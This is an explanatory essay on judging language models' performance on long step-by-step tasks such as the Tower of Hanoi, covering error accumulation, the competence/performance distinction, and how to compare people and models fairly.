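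### One mistake in a thousand moves

A solver can know the method and still fail because it occasionally makes a mistake. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes *m* moves without error with probability *p*ᵐ. For ten discs and an accuracy of 99.9%, this gives

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36

| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
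|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

The solver with 99.9% accuracy per move fails on ten discs 64% of the time, although by assumption it knows the method. A solver that had memorised only the first hundred moves would also fail, so a failed attempt does not by itself show whether the solver knows the method. For someone who needs the full list of moves, that failure rate is unacceptable whatever the reason.

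Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the researchers switched off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1. It then failed completely at eight discs instead of nine. This rules out picking tokens at random as the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes when it always picks the token it rates most probable.

A better objection is that if a model made mistakes at a constant rate, its first mistake would come after about the same number of moves whatever the size of the puzzle. But Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten discs and failed before move 50 with twelve.

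Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found one reason why the error rate might change. They separated planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right, but without reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

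Accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. They labelled ten discs in random order, so that a memorised solution would not work, and gave the models a rule for finding which disc to move from the move's number. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so move 12 uses the third disc. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves.

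The formula for independent errors did not fit their results well. They proposed that small inaccuracies in how a model weighs earlier tokens build up until they cause a wrong answer. In one simple case, their formula for the accuracy *a* on a task of *c* steps reduces to

*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *r* reflects the model's underlying level of noise. Suppose that both formulas give 50% accuracy at 100 steps. At 50 steps, independent errors would give 71% and accumulating ones 94%. At 200 steps, the figures are 25% and 16%. Accumulating errors therefore produce a sharper drop, which can look like a sudden loss of ability even though the model is following the same method throughout.

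The formula fitted most of the eight tasks Raju and Netrapalli tried, but it didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition until they made the model follow one fixed procedure. A good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. Accumulating noise also doesn't easily explain why two copies of Gemini would move discs in circles, so the models probably failed for more than one reason.

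### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. A speaker who knows the grammar of a language will still make mistakes when tired or distracted, and these don't show that the speaker lacks that knowledge. In 2020 Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons of people and machines. According to *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020), Firestone argued that two systems with similar competence may perform differently because of hardware limits such as memory.

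In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance and competence in ways that don't require a machine to know anything in the human sense. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats can pass an exam without understanding the subject, and a well-prepared student can fail from nerves.

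Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers studying language models tend to remember the cheat and forget the nervous student. They describe three kinds of "auxiliary factor" that can cause a competent model to fail:

- The test may demand something extra. In a study they cite, models often showed a better grasp of grammar when researchers compared the probabilities they gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when asked which sentence was better.
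- The model may have too little computation available. One experimental model, asked what was too big when some glow sticks didn't fit into jars, favoured "jars" at first but switched to "glow sticks" when it could process the question for longer.
- Another process may interfere. Small networks trained on a type of arithmetic can learn a general method and still give wrong answers because memorised examples get in the way.

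Writing out 1,023 moves is an auxiliary demand if the test is meant to show whether a model knows how to solve the puzzle, but it is the task itself if the test is meant to show whether the model can carry out a long procedure accurately. Shojaee and colleagues cared about both questions, while Lawsen's program tested only the first.

The idea is easy to misuse, because people can blame almost any failure on some auxiliary factor afterwards. A claim of hidden competence should therefore come with an experiment showing that the model succeeds once that factor is removed. Lawsen's explanation did poorly on this test, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when it had to write only a few moves at a time.

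A model's success can be as misleading as its failure. Funke and colleagues trained an image classifier to distinguish pictures containing a closed outline from pictures with only open lines. It scored 99.95% on new pictures of the same kind, while people scored 88% in a similar test. But its accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, which hardly affects people, so the high score didn't show that it had learned what a closed outline is.

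A second classifier, which could examine only small patches of the picture, still scored close to 90%. It used a loose end on a short line as a sign of an open outline, so the task didn't require following the outline. The first classifier probably used some other clue, because it did well on pictures where the loose-end clue no longer worked. Funke and colleagues add that the first classifier's failures on the altered pictures don't strictly prove that it lacked the concept.

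However, a different method is not necessarily worse. Millière and Rathkopf criticise the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. A model that uses an unfamiliar but general procedure for addition can add, whereas one that has only memorised a table of sums can't, because it will fail on sums outside the table.

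### Unequal conditions for people and models

When researchers compare people with models, the people often get help that the models don't. In a case that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the questions. When the prompts included a few worked examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Funke and colleagues similarly found that a reported difference between people and machines in recognising objects disappeared under more equal conditions.

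Unequal test conditions can also favour the model. In the car-wash survey, only the models had to give a reason for their answer, which may have led them to reconsider it.

### Why users need reliable performance

A wrong dose or a missed payment does the same harm whether the model lacked the ability or had it and slipped, so the distinction can seem irrelevant to someone relying on the model. Meyerson and colleagues note that an error rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent on an ordinary benchmark but makes failure inevitable on a task with many thousands of dependent steps. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which doesn't much help someone who gets only one answer.

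Shojaee and colleagues make a related argument against relying on tools, asking how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could be trusted to write complex programs or coordinate several tools. The argument is weaker than it sounds, since writing a ten-line program takes far fewer steps than carrying out 1,023 moves. But the model may not write a program unless asked, so the user still has to know to ask for one.

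The user's view is the right one for deciding whether to rely on a system, because that decision should depend on how the system performs under the conditions of use. Competence matters when the system fails and somebody has to fix it. Meyerson and colleagues could correct their model's mistakes by voting because it got most individual moves right. If it had usually chosen the same wrong move, they would have needed a different model or a better strategy.

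### What a fair comparison needs

People and models should get the same instructions, including any examples, practice and feedback. The instructions should also match the marking. Apple asked models to solve the block-stacking puzzle in the fewest moves, but its marking program accepted any valid solution. As Lawsen points out, finding the shortest solution can be much harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instructions may have attempted a harder task than the marking required.

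People and models should have the same tools. If people may use pen and paper, models should have somewhere to write intermediate steps, and if models may run code, people should have at least a calculator. Testing models both with and without tools is better still, because it measures what a user can get done with the model as well as what the model can do unaided.

A human baseline requires testing people, not assuming they would succeed. Shojaee and colleagues tested none, so nobody knows how many people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. Each move is easy, but writing the whole list might not be, so the ten-disc failures are doubtful examples of competency failures. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to answer questions from nine benchmarks of common sense and social understanding. On average, the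 people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. Many of the questions concerned matters of opinion, such as whether a remark was supportive, so a disagreement did not always mean that the person or the official answer was wrong.

Every question on a test should have a solution, unless the test deliberately includes impossible ones and gives credit for recognising them. For small puzzles, a program can check this by trying every possible sequence of moves. This check would have found the impossible River Crossing puzzles before any model attempted them.

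Finally, testers should pose the same problem in several ways. For the Tower of Hanoi, they could ask for the full list of moves, the next move from a given position, and a program that prints the solution, then repeat each request with the discs relabelled. A model that gives the right next move from any position but fails on the full list has trouble carrying out long sequences of steps. A model that can write the program but can't choose the next move may only be repeating a program it has memorised.
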